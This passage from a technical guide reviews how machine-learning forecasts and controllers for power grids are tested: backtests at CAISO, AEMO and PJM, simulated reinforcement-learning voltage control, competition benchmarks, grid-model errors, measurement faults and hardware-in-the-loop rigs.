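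Dividing ERCOT's megawatt errors for the week, the morning and the evening by the matching percentages gives about 2,800 megawatts in each case, so ERCOT seems to have divided by a fixed amount rather than by each hour's demand. Large flexible customers such as cryptocurrency miners tend to switch off when evening prices rise. If they did so that week, the evening error was more than 16% of their demand at the time. Testing on one week also cannot show how the models perform in a freeze, when the ten-day training window will usually contain no earlier freeze. ERCOT runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather.

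At PJM, a good backtest did not by itself lead to a working tool. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer team that tried to predict the power PJM exchanges with its neighbours. A method that combines many decision trees did exceptionally well on some of the borders, and the team planned to put it into service. PJM dropped the project because nobody had the job of evaluating and maintaining the model. The paper gives no error figures, so outsiders cannot judge how good the model was. Another PJM model used outage tickets to predict when new equipment would go live. It had the best balance of false alarms and misses among the methods tested, but each company's tickets needed different preparation, and PJM left the task to people. This daily work is easy to overlook in a backtest because the inputs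 are prepared only once.

### California's reserve model

The best-documented case is CAISO, which holds flexible generation ready to cover errors in its forecast of *net load* (demand minus wind and solar output). Until February 2023, it set the amount required with its histogram method, which took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of past errors for the same hour over the previous 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days. It then changed to *quantile regression*, which fits a curve to a chosen percentile of past errors instead of to their average. The curve lets the requirement rise or fall with the day's demand, wind and solar forecasts.

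CAISO tested the new method before launch. Zhou (2022), in *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)*, reported coverage similar to the old method with less reserve on average. But the data behind the choice of model were wrong, according to Jeong, because whoever built them had subtracted the forecast for the wrong time interval. The market monitor rebuilt the model and scored both methods on February to September 2023, using only earlier data for each forecast. These are the results for upward reserve in the 15-minute market:

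| | Regression, all hours | Histogram, all hours | Regression, 4–9 p.m. | Histogram, 4–9 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Average reserve required | 1,367 MW | 1,510 MW | 1,765 MW | 1,801 MW |
| Average size of a miss | 320 MW | 310 MW | 424 MW | 375 MW |

The regression saved 143 megawatts of reserve over all hours. In the evening, when the grid is under the most strain, it saved only 36 megawatts and the misses were larger. Jeong judged that neither method was clearly better.

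One of Jeong's checks takes little effort and is worth copying. The monitor replaced the regression's main predictor with random numbers and reran the regression. Average requirements through the day stayed close to the real model's, except in a few morning hours when they differed by about 500 megawatts. A model that performs almost as well on noise is not learning much from its inputs. Only 35% of the regression's coefficients were statistically distinguishable from zero.

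A shortage of extreme cases probably explains part of this. The model had about 205 past observations for each weekend hour, so a forecast of the most extreme 2.5% rests on about five of them. On weekdays it rests on about 13. With so few observations, the fitted curve sometimes produced wildly extreme values. Before CAISO's software applied its upper and lower caps, the regression's requirements ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 megawatts, on a grid whose record demand is a little over 50,000. Roughly 0.8% of the values were beyond 10,000 megawatts in either direction. Scoring only the capped output would hide these values, so a backtest should score a model both with and without its safety limits and count how often the limits apply.

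Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to the histogram method while it developed something better. CAISO kept the regression, and Motley (2024) told its board in *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis* that staff would test modifications. In 2025, staff tried other ways of choosing the training sample, with mixed results. CAISO's *Imbalance Reserves Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (2025) shows that coverage in several areas moved away from the 97.5% target.

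According to the monitor's 2025 figures, the regression covered 96.7% of upward errors in the 15-minute market, against a target of 97.5%. About a third more intervals fell outside the range than intended, 3.3% instead of 2.5%. The histogram method would have covered 97.4% but required 178 megawatts more reserve. Either method could be a reasonable choice, but the case for the regression is weaker than it appeared in the 2022 simulation. CAISO could have known this before launch if the test data had been right.

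CAISO also uses the model to check whether each area in the western market has enough flexible generation for the coming hour, and the model's errors were larger in this check. Coverage was between 88% and 92%, against a target of 95%. The model was trained on errors in forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead, but the check uses forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead, and errors grow with lead time. The histogram method also missed the target for the same reason.

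In the day-ahead process, by contrast, coverage was too high. Settings meant to cover half of all errors covered about 80%, largely because the model predicted the worst quarter-hour in each hour while the monitor scored all four. The monitor estimated that the 50% setting made the requirement about 850 megawatts too high, and customers pay for the extra capacity.

Backtests of a formula also miss mistakes in the software that applies it. The monitor's *Flexible Ramping Product Enhancements Demand Curve Implementation Error* (2023) is about such a mistake, which CAISO made when it launched the enhanced product.

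### Reserve alerts in Australia and reserve setting in Britain

Australia's system operator, AEMO, warns the market when it expects spare generation to fall below a threshold. The threshold depends partly on a *forecast uncertainty measure*, an estimate, in megawatts, of how wrong the forecasts could be. The measure raises the threshold whenever it exceeds the largest single loss the region must be ready for. In 2024 AEMO proposed replacing the model that produces the measure, a probabilistic network from an outside vendor, with its own quantile regression. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) ran both models on 2023 data and counted the alerts each would have triggered.

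The new regression model gave eight fewer alert days than the old model in New South Wales, five fewer in South Australia and one fewer in Queensland, and the same number in the other two regions. AEMO considered the difference immaterial, partly because most disagreements concerned forecasts two days or more ahead. But on the days when the models disagreed, the new one was much less cautious. AEMO's list of those days adds up to 87 half-hours of alerts from the old model and 11 from the new one. On 26 June 2023 in South Australia, the old model raised alerts for 21 half-hours and the new one raised none.

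Counting alerts shows how far two models agree but doesn't show which is right. AEMO plotted the spare capacity that followed for three example periods, but a full test would do this for every day the models disagreed and classify each alert as needed or needless. Missed alerts and needless alerts both cost money. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AEMO's ST PASA Replacement Project* (May 2026) argued that poor forecasting can lead to unnecessary alerts that add substantial costs for consumers. AEMO's proposal describes training data going back to 2012 but gives no end date, so the replay was not a true backtest if the data included 2023.

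AEMO is replacing the wider process for assessing reserves. According to its *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2026), AEMO published a first report on tests using past data in April 2026 and planned to start running the new system in parallel in November, before new guidelines take effect on 31 March 2027.

AEMO's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* covers a September 2024 meeting of six system operators, including Great Britain's NESO. Most of them were exploring machine learning for forecasting and reserve setting. NESO's dynamic reserve setting, which predicts the next day's reserve needs, would quickly run short of extreme cases to test on. Over the 365 evenings in a year, a reserve level meant to be enough 99% of the time should fail three or four times, and a model that failed twice as often as intended would fail about seven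 times. One year of data can barely tell these apart. California's day-ahead regression, with 180 observations per hour, found a statistically significant pattern at the 97.5th percentile only 1% of the time. Pooling neighbouring hours or using more years gives more cases, but the grid had less solar in the older years.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

A backtest assumes that the outcome would have been the same whichever forecast the operator had used. This holds for the weather but not when people or machines act on the forecast, and reserve alerts are meant to make people act. Suppose AEMO's old model warned of a shortage, generators responded by offering more capacity, and the evening passed without trouble. The record would show plenty of spare capacity, so the alert would look needless. A new model that issued no alert would score better on that evening, even though there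 might have been a shortage without the old model's alert.

Operators can sometimes correct past data for the effects of their own actions. If a control room expected a shortfall of 300 megawatts and started 250 megawatts of generation, the recorded shortfall is 50 megawatts, but the forecast should be scored against the 300 that would have occurred otherwise. The Swiss imbalance forecast needs this kind of correction because it feeds automatic balancing, which changes the imbalance data the model receives next. Solar records also need it when operators have ordered solar farms to reduce output.

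Sometimes the forecast affects which cases enter the test. CAISO's requirement for upward reserve applies to the group of areas that have passed its check on flexible generation, and that check includes an uncertainty figure from the same regression. A higher figure makes the check harder to pass. Areas that fail leave the group, which changes the group's combined error. Replaying 2025 with a different model would therefore require recalculating which areas would have passed, and the areas might have offered different amounts of generation if the requirement had been different.

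## Testing dispatch and voltage controllers in simulation

Past data are a weaker test for a learned controller than for a forecaster, because the controller changes the grid it responds to. If the five-minute voltage controller would have switched on a capacitor bank at 10:00 but the operators did not, the data recorded from 10:05 onwards come from a grid with that bank switched off.

An owner can still run the controller on the recording and compare its choices with the operators'. This is an *open-loop* test, in which the controller's output does not affect the grid it observes. It catches absurd choices with little effort but misses errors that build up over time. For example, a dispatch controller that discharges a battery too early every afternoon would look harmless, because the battery's recorded charge at 6 p.m. reflects the operators' decisions. In a *closed-loop* test, each action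 changes the conditions for the next one, so the battery would be empty at the evening peak. This requires a grid that responds to the controller, and at this stage an owner can safely use only a simulated one.

### One run of the loop

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple version of the loop. Their method preceded a voltage controller that operators later tried in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. They used a standard test grid with 14 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. One run goes like this:

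1. Sample an operating point. Diao and colleagues varied each load between 80% and 120% of normal and adjusted the generators to match.
2. Apply a contingency. They removed one line at random from a list of four.
3. Run a power flow and give the controller the resulting voltages and line flows.
4. Let the controller act. Theirs set the voltage target of each of five generators to one of five levels between 95% and 105%.
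5. Recompute the power flow and check every voltage again.
6. Stop if all voltages are within limits, if the power flow has no solution, or if the controller has used up its attempts. Otherwise go back to step 4.
7. Score the run on the limits broken and the number of actions used.

When a power flow calculation has no solution, the grid usually could not have carried that load in that state, so the run should count as a failure. Software that silently drops such runs will make a controller look better than it is.

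The sampling in step 1 usually gets too little attention. If eleven equal loads vary independently between 80% and 120%, their variations mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of total demand is only about 3.5%. A test set of 10,000 such cases would contain very few with the whole grid heavily loaded, even though real demand rises everywhere at once on a cold evening. Owners can avoid this by starting from recorded hours, scaling them up, and adding cases at the edges of the operating envelope.

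The loop above also ends as soon as the voltages are back within limits, so it will miss a controller that switches the same capacitor on and off all afternoon. Simulations of a controller that acts every five minutes need to run for days to catch this.

### Training by trial and reward

Many learned controllers acquire their behaviour in the same kind of loop, through *reinforcement learning*. The controller tries an action, the simulator returns a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, used this method in a study with ISO New England, the system operator for six north-eastern US states. Their reward for each step was

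- R₁ + F if every voltage is between 95% and 105% of normal
- −R₂ + F if some voltage is outside that range but all are between 80% and 120%
- a large penalty otherwise.

F is an optional extra term. The score for a run is the average over its steps, so training favours quick repairs. With made-up values of 100 for R₁, 20 for R₂ and zero for F, a controller that repairs the voltages in one step scores 100. A controller that needs two steps scores (−20 + 100)/2 = 40, and one that needs three scores 20.

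The *deep Q-network*, one of three algorithms in the study, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. After each trial it corrects the estimate:

Q ← Q + α × (r + γ × max Q′ − Q),

where r is the reward just received, max Q′ the best estimate available in the next state, γ a discount on later rewards, and α the size of the correction. If Q was 20, the action earned 100 and the run ended there, an α of 0.1 raises Q to 28. A neural network stores the estimates because a grid has far too many states for a table. This algorithm picks from a fixed menu, which had 625 combinations of voltage targets in one of the tests. The other two can choose any value in a range.

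The reward is a poor substitute for the requirements document. This formula gives the same penalty when one voltage is at 94.9% as when every voltage is at 81%. It also omits N-1 security, so a controller could get the maximum reward while leaving the grid unable to withstand the next line failure. The owner should score simulated runs against the written pass criteria, with measurements that were not used in training.

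### The ISO New England study

Shi and colleagues based their tests on a system operator's concerns, one of which was that the line data in a grid model are never exactly right. The *impedance* of a line, its opposition to the flow of current, determines how power divides among the lines and how far voltage drops along them. The team trained controllers on four versions of the data: correct, with an 8% error on one line, with a 20% error on one line, and with random errors of up to 20% either way on every line. They then tested all the controllers on the correct model. They used 10,000 runs for training and 5,000 for testing, and repeated the procedure five times.

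Controllers trained on wrong data still tended to correct the voltages in one step. With energy losses added to the reward, the wrong data affected losses more than voltages. But these tests used the 14-bus grid and a synthetic 200-bus grid, so they do not show that equally large errors in New England's own model would be harmless.

The outage tests did use that model. It has about 21,000 buses, but the team merged those joined only by circuit breakers, leaving about 1,200 buses and 3,400 lines and other branches. They trained a controller on 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on 10 new outages across 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltages in a single step every time.

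This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than 5,000 successes suggest because the scenarios share only ten outages. If n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), which would be 1 in 1,700 if all 5,000 scenarios were independent. If the controller's success depends only on the outage and not on the load, the study in effect ran ten trials, and the controller could fail on as many as a quarter of all outages and still produce this result. The reduced model has about 3,400 possible single outages and 5.8 million pairs. To support the limit of one dangerous decision in 5,300 from the voltage example, an owner would need about 16,000 independent scenarios without a failure.

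In some runs, disconnecting the line was enough to bring the voltages back within limits. An evaluator should count these runs separately, because a controller that does nothing would pass them.

The most useful numbers for a buyer come from a test on the 200-bus grid, which had 17 *tap-changing transformers*. These adjust voltage by moving a mechanical contact, and they wear out with use. The team trained three controllers on voltage alone, then retrained them with an extra reward (ε in the table) for each transformer they left untouched.

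| Cases out of 10,000 in which the controller moved 16 or 17 transformers | ε = 0 (voltage only) | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 9,828 | 80 | 0 |
| Controller 2 | 8,398 | 134 | 0 |
| Controller 3 | 3,651 | 464 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues wrote that 2,605 of controller 1's cases "required" moving all 17 transformers. The table's later columns suggest otherwise, since with ε at 3 the controller never moved more than 11, but the table does not show whether the voltages stayed within limits. The controller had moved nearly all the transformers because nothing in its reward discouraged it. The three controllers also behaved very differently under the same reward, so an owner has to test the particular trained network that will go into service.

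The evidence supports the claim that a learned controller can quickly correct the steady-state voltages of a simulated grid, including after outages it has not encountered before. The paper's conclusion that the tests proved the controllers' "suitability for real-world power grid management" goes beyond this evidence. The controllers never ran on live measurements, and the tests compared the algorithms only with one another, not with the operators' existing method. The sampling also spread each input evenly over its range, which doesn't guarantee that it covered the combinations of inputs that occur on a cold evening.

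Power flow simulation also leaves out fast dynamics. It calculates the voltages at which the grid settles, but two control actions can lead to the same final voltages by very different paths, and on one of them the voltage might dip far enough to disconnect a solar farm. *Time-domain simulation* calculates the path by solving the equations for generators and their controls in small time steps.

Vittal and Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Based Preventive and Corrective Control to Prevent Cascading Failures*, trained a controller in a time-domain simulation of a 9-bus grid and a synthetic 2,000-bus grid of Texas. The controller adjusted generators' voltage targets after sudden load changes, and voltage recovered quickly where conventional control alone would have let it decline slowly. They also experimented with adding the voltage's rate of change to the reward, which a power flow calculation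 cannot provide. Time-domain runs take much longer than power flow runs, so an owner could reserve them for the worst cases the power flow runs identify. Testing the effect of delays inside physical devices requires connecting the devices themselves to a real-time simulator.

### From competitions to benchmarks

Test results from different teams' simulators are hard to compare. RTE, the French system operator, addressed this with a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mostly by changing its topology. The competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), a paper on a controller inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero.

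The 2019 contest used a 14-bus grid with 20 lines. Its organisers scored the final entries on ten secret scenarios and required the winners to publish their code, as *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports. Both rules are worth copying in a procurement. Entries based on reinforcement learning did best. The 2020 contest used a larger grid, with 59 lines and 22 generators according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One track that year added unplanned outages, and another tested entries on patterns of generation and demand that they had not trained on.

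*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) reports that four of the top five entries in both competition tracks combined learning with simulation. The fifth used no learning and simulated candidates from a precomputed list. So learned networks gained a good deal from testing their proposals in a power flow before use, and an owner should include a simple search like the fifth entry's among the baselines. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that the winning team came from Baidu and had no expertise in power systems. The organisers nevertheless intended the controllers to assist operators, not to be fully autonomous.

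Competition entries differed in their inputs and permitted actions, which made it hard to tell why an entry scored well. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) standardized both in a benchmark built with staff from system operators in France, Britain and Germany. Its main score is survival, the share of a simulated month for which the grid keeps running without losing customers or splitting apart.

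On the 14-bus grid, the best standard algorithm scored 0.99 with a rule that it should do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit, and 0.74 without the rule. On the 36-bus and 118-bus grids, no algorithm scored above 0.29, so the simulated grid collapsed after eight or nine days on average. With explicit penalties for overloads on the smallest grid, the controllers overloaded lines even more, probably because they failed to learn the task at all.

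These scores come from standard algorithms with at most 48 hours of computing and a menu of 50 switching actions, so learned controllers may be able to score higher. Even high scores would be weak evidence for an operator, because the benchmark disconnects random lines but does not test the loss of each component individually. A controller could survive the month while leaving the grid short of N-1 security for most of it. Marchesini and colleagues list this limitation, along with synthetic data and grids far smaller than real ones. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists the gap between these test grids and real ones as an open problem.

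Training and evaluating the baselines in one benchmark took about 120,000 processor hours, or nearly 14 years on a single processor core. To reduce computing time, the later benchmark *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) runs the power flow on the same graphics processors as the learning algorithm, which avoids moving data back and forth at every step.

One of the benchmark's five tasks is dispatch, in which the controller switches 54 generators on and off and sets their output in half-hour steps over a day, using British demand data on a 118-bus grid. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, and the benchmark scores line overloads and reserve shortfalls separately. Separate scores suit validation better than a single total, in which a low operating cost can hide an overload. The benchmark also includes stress conditions outside the training data. But the dispatch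 task uses a simplified power flow model that leaves out voltage, so a dispatch that passes could still cause voltage problems.

### When the grid model is wrong

All of these tests depend on the simulated grid behaving like the real one, but simulations misrepresent many solar farms, wind farms and batteries. These plants connect to the grid through inverters, and software in the inverters controls how the plants respond to a disturbance. NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. The causes it identified included poor models and poor study practices.

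NERC then asked plant owners for their equipment settings and compared them with the models planners use for whole interconnected grids. It had data for 150 plants.

| Setting | Share of plants where the equipment and the grid model matched |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency changes at all | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 30% |
| How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 46% |
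| Voltage below which it switches to its fault response | 27% |
| Voltage above which it switches to its fault response | 37% |

The owners reported the equipment figures themselves, and many struggled to find the information, so part of the mismatch may be reporting error. Reporting error would still mean that nobody had reliable settings to put in the model.

Suppose a plant's model switches to its fault response when voltage falls below 85%, but the real plant switches at 92%. The example voltage controller may let voltage fall to 90% after an outage. At 91%, the simulated plant operates normally, but the real plant changes the current it feeds into the grid and may cut its output, which can lower the voltage further. More simulated runs would repeat this mistake, and so would an action check that uses the same model.

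The wrong line data in the New England study do not cover errors in inverter settings. A 20% error in a line's impedance shifts the calculated voltages, whereas a wrong inverter setting can determine whether a power station keeps running. The power flow model also omits most of these settings.

Some of the errors follow from how planners accept models. Quint, in slides for NERC, warned that the industry was confusing checks on a model's accuracy with checks on whether the plant would perform well, which gave developers a reason to submit models that "look good" but differ from the equipment. NERC first relied on voluntary recommendations, but according to its *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025), plant owners were not implementing them.

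Mandatory rules have since become stricter. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), published in February, approved MOD-033-3. It requires planning coordinators to compare their grid models with the real grid's behaviour at least every 24 months, both under steady conditions and during a dynamic event. The main change from the previous version is that the models must include inverter-based plants. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2021-01 System Model Validation with IBRs* (2025) cites FERC's earlier direction that planners simulate actual events and modify the model if the simulation is not accurate enough.

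The same order approved a standard that requires owners of inverter-based plants to supply detailed models of their equipment, but it exempts older plants whose manufacturers no longer support such models. Six system operators, including ISO New England, asked FERC to remove the exemption because it would prevent them from studying their grids accurately. FERC refused, noting that owners would have to develop the models through expensive tests that could endanger the grid. A learned controller in an area with many older solar farms will therefore keep operating alongside plants that its simulator represents only generically. Two years is also a long interval for a controller that is retrained every few months, so its owner should repeat the comparison before each retraining, using the most recent disturbances in the controller's region.

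Engineers can also correct a simulator's errors with a learned model. In *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the difference between a physical simulator's output and the measured response. Adding this prediction to the simulator's output cut the error by about 88% on a 68-bus grid.

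The "measured" responses in this test came from another simulation, with different inverter settings and less damping. The neural network also trained on 1,000 disturbances, all of them sudden load changes. Real grids record far fewer large disturbances, and data on load changes don't show how a grid responds to capacitor switching or an unusual topology. This is a serious limit because a learned controller may try actions that operators never took. When the team changed the simulated grid again and supplied 50 new disturbances, the team's best network did not reproduce the new oscillations after ordinary retraining and needed a special adaptation step.

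Mukherjee and colleagues recommend testing each updated correction on disturbances held back from training and comparing it with the uncorrected simulator before using it. Until such corrections have worked on real recordings, it is safer to test the controller on many versions of the grid model, varying inverter settings as widely as NERC found them to vary, and to report the worst result as well as the average.

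### Missing, stale and falsified measurements

A controller can also fail on a perfect grid model if its measurements are wrong. Testers simulate this by altering the measurements the controller receives while leaving the simulated grid unchanged.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a learned topology controller on the 14-bus competition grid and averaged the results over 35 runs of up to four weeks. In the mildest test, each five-minute step had a fixed chance of starting a new fault in one measurement. A fifth of the faults set the measurement to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. Each fault lasted half an hour on average.

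The controller kept more than 90% of its normal survival time and total reward with up to an 80% chance of a new fault at each step. Its reward per action fell much further because it took more actions. Those extra actions added wear on switches, which an evaluator who looked only at survival would have missed.

Tjhay and colleagues then tried deliberate manipulation. One attack shifted every measurement by up to 10%, which the grid's own data checks may not detect, in the direction that made the controller's preferred action look worse. It had little effect, changing fewer than 2 decisions per 1,000 steps. The other attack used reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere. It changed about 53 decisions per 1,000 and cut survival time, total reward and reward per action to below 30% of normal. Random faults at the highest rate changed 34 decisions per 1,000 but did far less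 harm, which suggests that the harm depended more on which decisions changed, and when, than on how many.

The result partly reflects missing input checks. The trained attacker could also replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, which simple range checks could often catch. It had trained through many attempts against the controller, which a real intruder could make only with access to the controller or a good copy. An owner should run the attack with and without the input checks to learn how much protection they give.

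Stale values need a separate test because a frozen reading looks plausible. Suppose a sensor in the example region freezes at 94%, just below the lower limit. The controller switches in a capacitor and raises the generators' targets, which adds about 3 points of voltage. The reading stays at 94%, so the controller does the same five minutes later. After four cycles the true voltage is 106%, above the upper limit. Testers should freeze each important measurement in turn, for periods from a few minutes to several hours, and check that the controller stops or hands over to its fallback.

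This controller requires valid readings from at least 38 of 40 substations. Only 780 pairs of substations are possible, so a tester can simulate missing readings from every pair at the most stressed operating points. Losing readings from a third substation should always trigger the fallback.

Developers can also include bad data in training. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes learned voltage controllers as highly vulnerable to measurement errors and cyberattacks, and proposes training them on deliberately altered readings. The method limits how far each reading can be from its true value. Training on errors of up to 10% doesn't cover a sensor that reads zero, so the tests should include faults well outside the training limit.

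## Testing plant controllers and protection relays with real hardware

A software simulation usually gives a controller exact measurements with no delay and waits for it to finish calculating. On a real grid, measurements are noisy and slightly old, commands take time to reach the equipment, and the controller may run on a small industrial computer that also runs other programs. A *hardware-in-the-loop test* recreates these conditions by connecting the real device to a grid simulation that runs in real time.

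### What software leaves out

Wang (2024), in *Integrate Latimer Controls’ Solution into RTAC*, describes how engineers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) ran into processor limits when they moved a neural network onto an industrial controller of the kind that solar plants use. The network estimates how much power each of a plant's 27 inverters could produce, and each estimate takes thousands of multiplications and additions. Its developers had written it in MATLAB, which is designed for such arithmetic, but the controller's language is designed for simple control logic. The engineers tried a ready-made library for matrix arithmetic and found that writing out each multiplication was faster. They still had to allow the network one second per estimate, so they ran the messages and the rest of the control logic in a separate four-millisecond cycle.

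The controller received measurements once a second and sent its estimate of available output to the system operator every six seconds. If these cycles are out of step, the operator's figure can be about nine seconds old: up to one second before the network reads a measurement, one for the calculation, one until a newer result replaces it, and six until the next message. If a cloud is cutting the plant's available output by 1 megawatt per second, that figure can be about 9 megawatts too high. A simulation that does everything in one step would not show this error.

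Measurement noise can be just as disruptive. Suppose the voltage controller from the earlier example switches a capacitor whenever a reading falls below 95%, and the true voltage is steady at 95.1%. If the noise is random with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 31% of readings fall below the limit. The controller then gets 89 false prompts a day to switch a capacitor, although it may switch capacitors only 14 times a day.

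Moving the code also exposed ordinary mistakes. A wrong unit conversion looked like a time delay on the plots, which could easily have led the engineers to look for a fault in the communication link. Some bugs were in the original MATLAB code, and the simple method used for comparison also picked the wrong inverters at first. The team found these errors by running the old and new versions against the same simulated plant until the results matched, and any owner can do the same.

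The team stored the network's weights in text files that staff can replace without changing the program. This makes retraining convenient but also makes it easy to install an untested network.

### How the rig works

A hardware-in-the-loop test goes through these steps:

1. A *real-time simulator* solves the equations of the simulated grid in very short steps. In NREL's solar tests each step covered 50 microseconds, or about 330 steps per cycle of a 60-hertz grid. The simulator must finish each step within the time that the step represents. A run in which it falls behind is invalid.
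2. A *signal interface* turns the simulated voltages and currents into what the device would receive in the field. For a relay, these are electrical signals on its input terminals. For a plant controller, they are mostly messages in industrial protocols. The layout in Ashok's *Leveraging Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing to Improve Model Fidelity and Accuracy* also includes an imitation of the communication network, where testers can add delay or drop messages.
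3. The *device under test* runs the same software and settings that it will have in service.
4. The device's commands go back through the interface. The simulator opens the simulated breaker or changes the simulated inverter's output, and the next step starts from the new state. This closes the loop.
5. Testers repeat the run with faults, lost messages and bad readings, and record what the device did and how long it took.

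In a *controller test*, the device and the simulator exchange only signals, so engineers can test a controller for a 135-megawatt plant on a laboratory bench. In a *power test*, a real inverter or battery exchanges power with an amplifier that reproduces the simulated voltage at its terminals, and sensors feed the resulting current back into the simulation. Wang, Simpson and colleagues did this with real solar inverters and a full-scale model of a utility's distribution grid in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of an Advanced Distributed Energy Resource Management Algorithm*. A power test can reveal how an inverter's own electronics react, whereas a controller test relies on assumptions about that reaction.

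Power tests are limited by the size of the equipment, and the amplifier adds a small delay that can make the loop oscillate when the real grid would not. Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2025) built a rig at the University of Vermont with solar panels, a battery, an electrolyser and inverters, all of kilowatt scale, and demonstrated it with a controller test.

Test rigs can also check the software models used in earlier tests. Kamalhosseini, Wagner and colleagues (2026) connected a physical power plant controller to a real-time simulator and compared its behaviour with that of its software model, following the German grid code. An owner who skips this comparison may be relying on simulations of a controller that differs from the installed one.

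### Estimating what a solar plant could produce

The network that Wang's team moved onto the industrial controller lets a solar plant act as reserve. A plant can hold back part of its output and supply it when the grid needs more, but its operator must know the plant's *potential high limit*, the power it would produce without curtailment. Nobody can measure that limit directly while the inverters are running below it.

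The usual method runs some of the inverters (half of them in NREL's tests) at full output and scales up their total to estimate how much the whole plant could produce. The plant can then hold back power only from the remaining inverters, and the estimate is wrong when a cloud covers one group but not the other. Latimer Controls developed the neural network as an alternative. The network estimates each inverter's limit from the last ten measurements of current and voltage on its solar-panel side.

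Cai, Julien and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on a simulated 135-megawatt plant, with a second real-time computer acting as the plant controller. Three of the eight authors worked for Latimer. The sunlight data came from a sensor network in Hawaii that recorded every second. The team chose one sunny and one partly shaded day and took 15 minutes from the morning, noon and evening of each. They tested four tasks in each window: holding a constant output, keeping a fixed number of megawatts in reserve, keeping a fixed percentage in reserve, and shutting down and restarting quickly. That made 24 runs for each method.

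The network's average error was 2.9%, compared with 9.7% for the usual method, and the network followed the operator's orders more closely in 18 of the 24 runs.

Five of the six runs in which the network followed orders less closely than the usual method were in the evening. When the plant had to keep a set reserve, the network fell further short than the usual method in all four evening runs. On the partly shaded evening with a fixed reserve, its average shortfall was 1.62, compared with 0.01 for the usual method (the paper gives no unit, but megawatts would fit). A reserve shortfall matters more to a system operator than the average error, especially in the evening.

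Cai and colleagues called their comparison preliminary and left closed-loop tests for later. *A CHIL Validation of Machine Learning-Assisted Methods for Real-Time Controls* (2024) describes closed-loop tests in which the plant responded to the automatic signals that system operators send every few seconds to balance the grid. The project's final report, NREL's *Performance Evaluation of Intelligent Solar Control Software Through Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2025), covers closed-loop tests with a real industrial controller and a simulated 39-bus grid.

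| | Early tests (2024) | Final report (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Prototype on a real-time computer | Industrial plant controller |
| Weather | Six 15-minute windows from two days | Nine scenarios |
| Average error, neural network | 2.9% | 7.40% |
| Average error, usual method | 9.7% | 9.46% |
| Reduction in error | 70% | 22% |

The usual method did about as well as before, but the network's error more than doubled. The new controller is probably not the cause, because Wang reported that the industrial controller and the earlier computer gave identical results in a comparison run. More varied weather seems a likelier explanation. The early tests used only an hour and a half of sunlight data, and two days are a small sample of cloud conditions.

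NREL also scored both methods with performance measures from a 2023 Georgia Power request for proposals. The network's error stayed below 5% for at least 95% of the time in three of the nine scenarios, while the usual method achieved this in none. A buyer who required this in every scenario would therefore have to reject both methods. NREL concluded that the tests reduce the risk of a field installation. That is fair for the software, since the network runs on the real controller with real protocols and beat the usual method in seven scenarios.

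### When the rig disagrees with the training data

Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues (2025) report the largest gap between software and rig results in *SafePowerGraph-HIL*. They used data from an ordinary power flow program to train a neural network to do power flow calculations for a 9-bus grid. The network predicts the voltage and angle at each bus and the power of the generator that balances the grid, but it does not control anything. The team then ran the same grid on a real-time simulator, changed the loads every two and a half minutes, and collected the measurements through the kind of monitoring system that control rooms use.

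| Average squared error | Bus voltages and angles | Balancing generator |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on data from the training software | 0.00062 | 0.00029 |
| Tested on data from the rig | 2.05784 | 0.04302 |
| After further training on rig data | 1.78922 | 0.01075 |

On the rig, the error for the bus voltages was about 3,300 times as large. Further training on 500 operating points from the rig cut it by only 13%, but cut the error for the balancing generator by 75%. Ma and colleagues took these results as proof that training on rig data is necessary and effective. For the bus voltages, the evidence supports only the claim that it is necessary. They normalised the errors but did not explain how. If they divided by the variance of the data, as is common, an error above 1 is worse than always guessing the average.

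The rig contained no physical grid either, so the difference was between two simulations of the same nine buses. The cause could be measurement noise, different equipment models, or simply a different reference point for angles. The paper does not identify which. An owner who sees a jump this large should find the cause before retraining, because further training can hide a wrong unit or sign without correcting it.

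### Dependability and security

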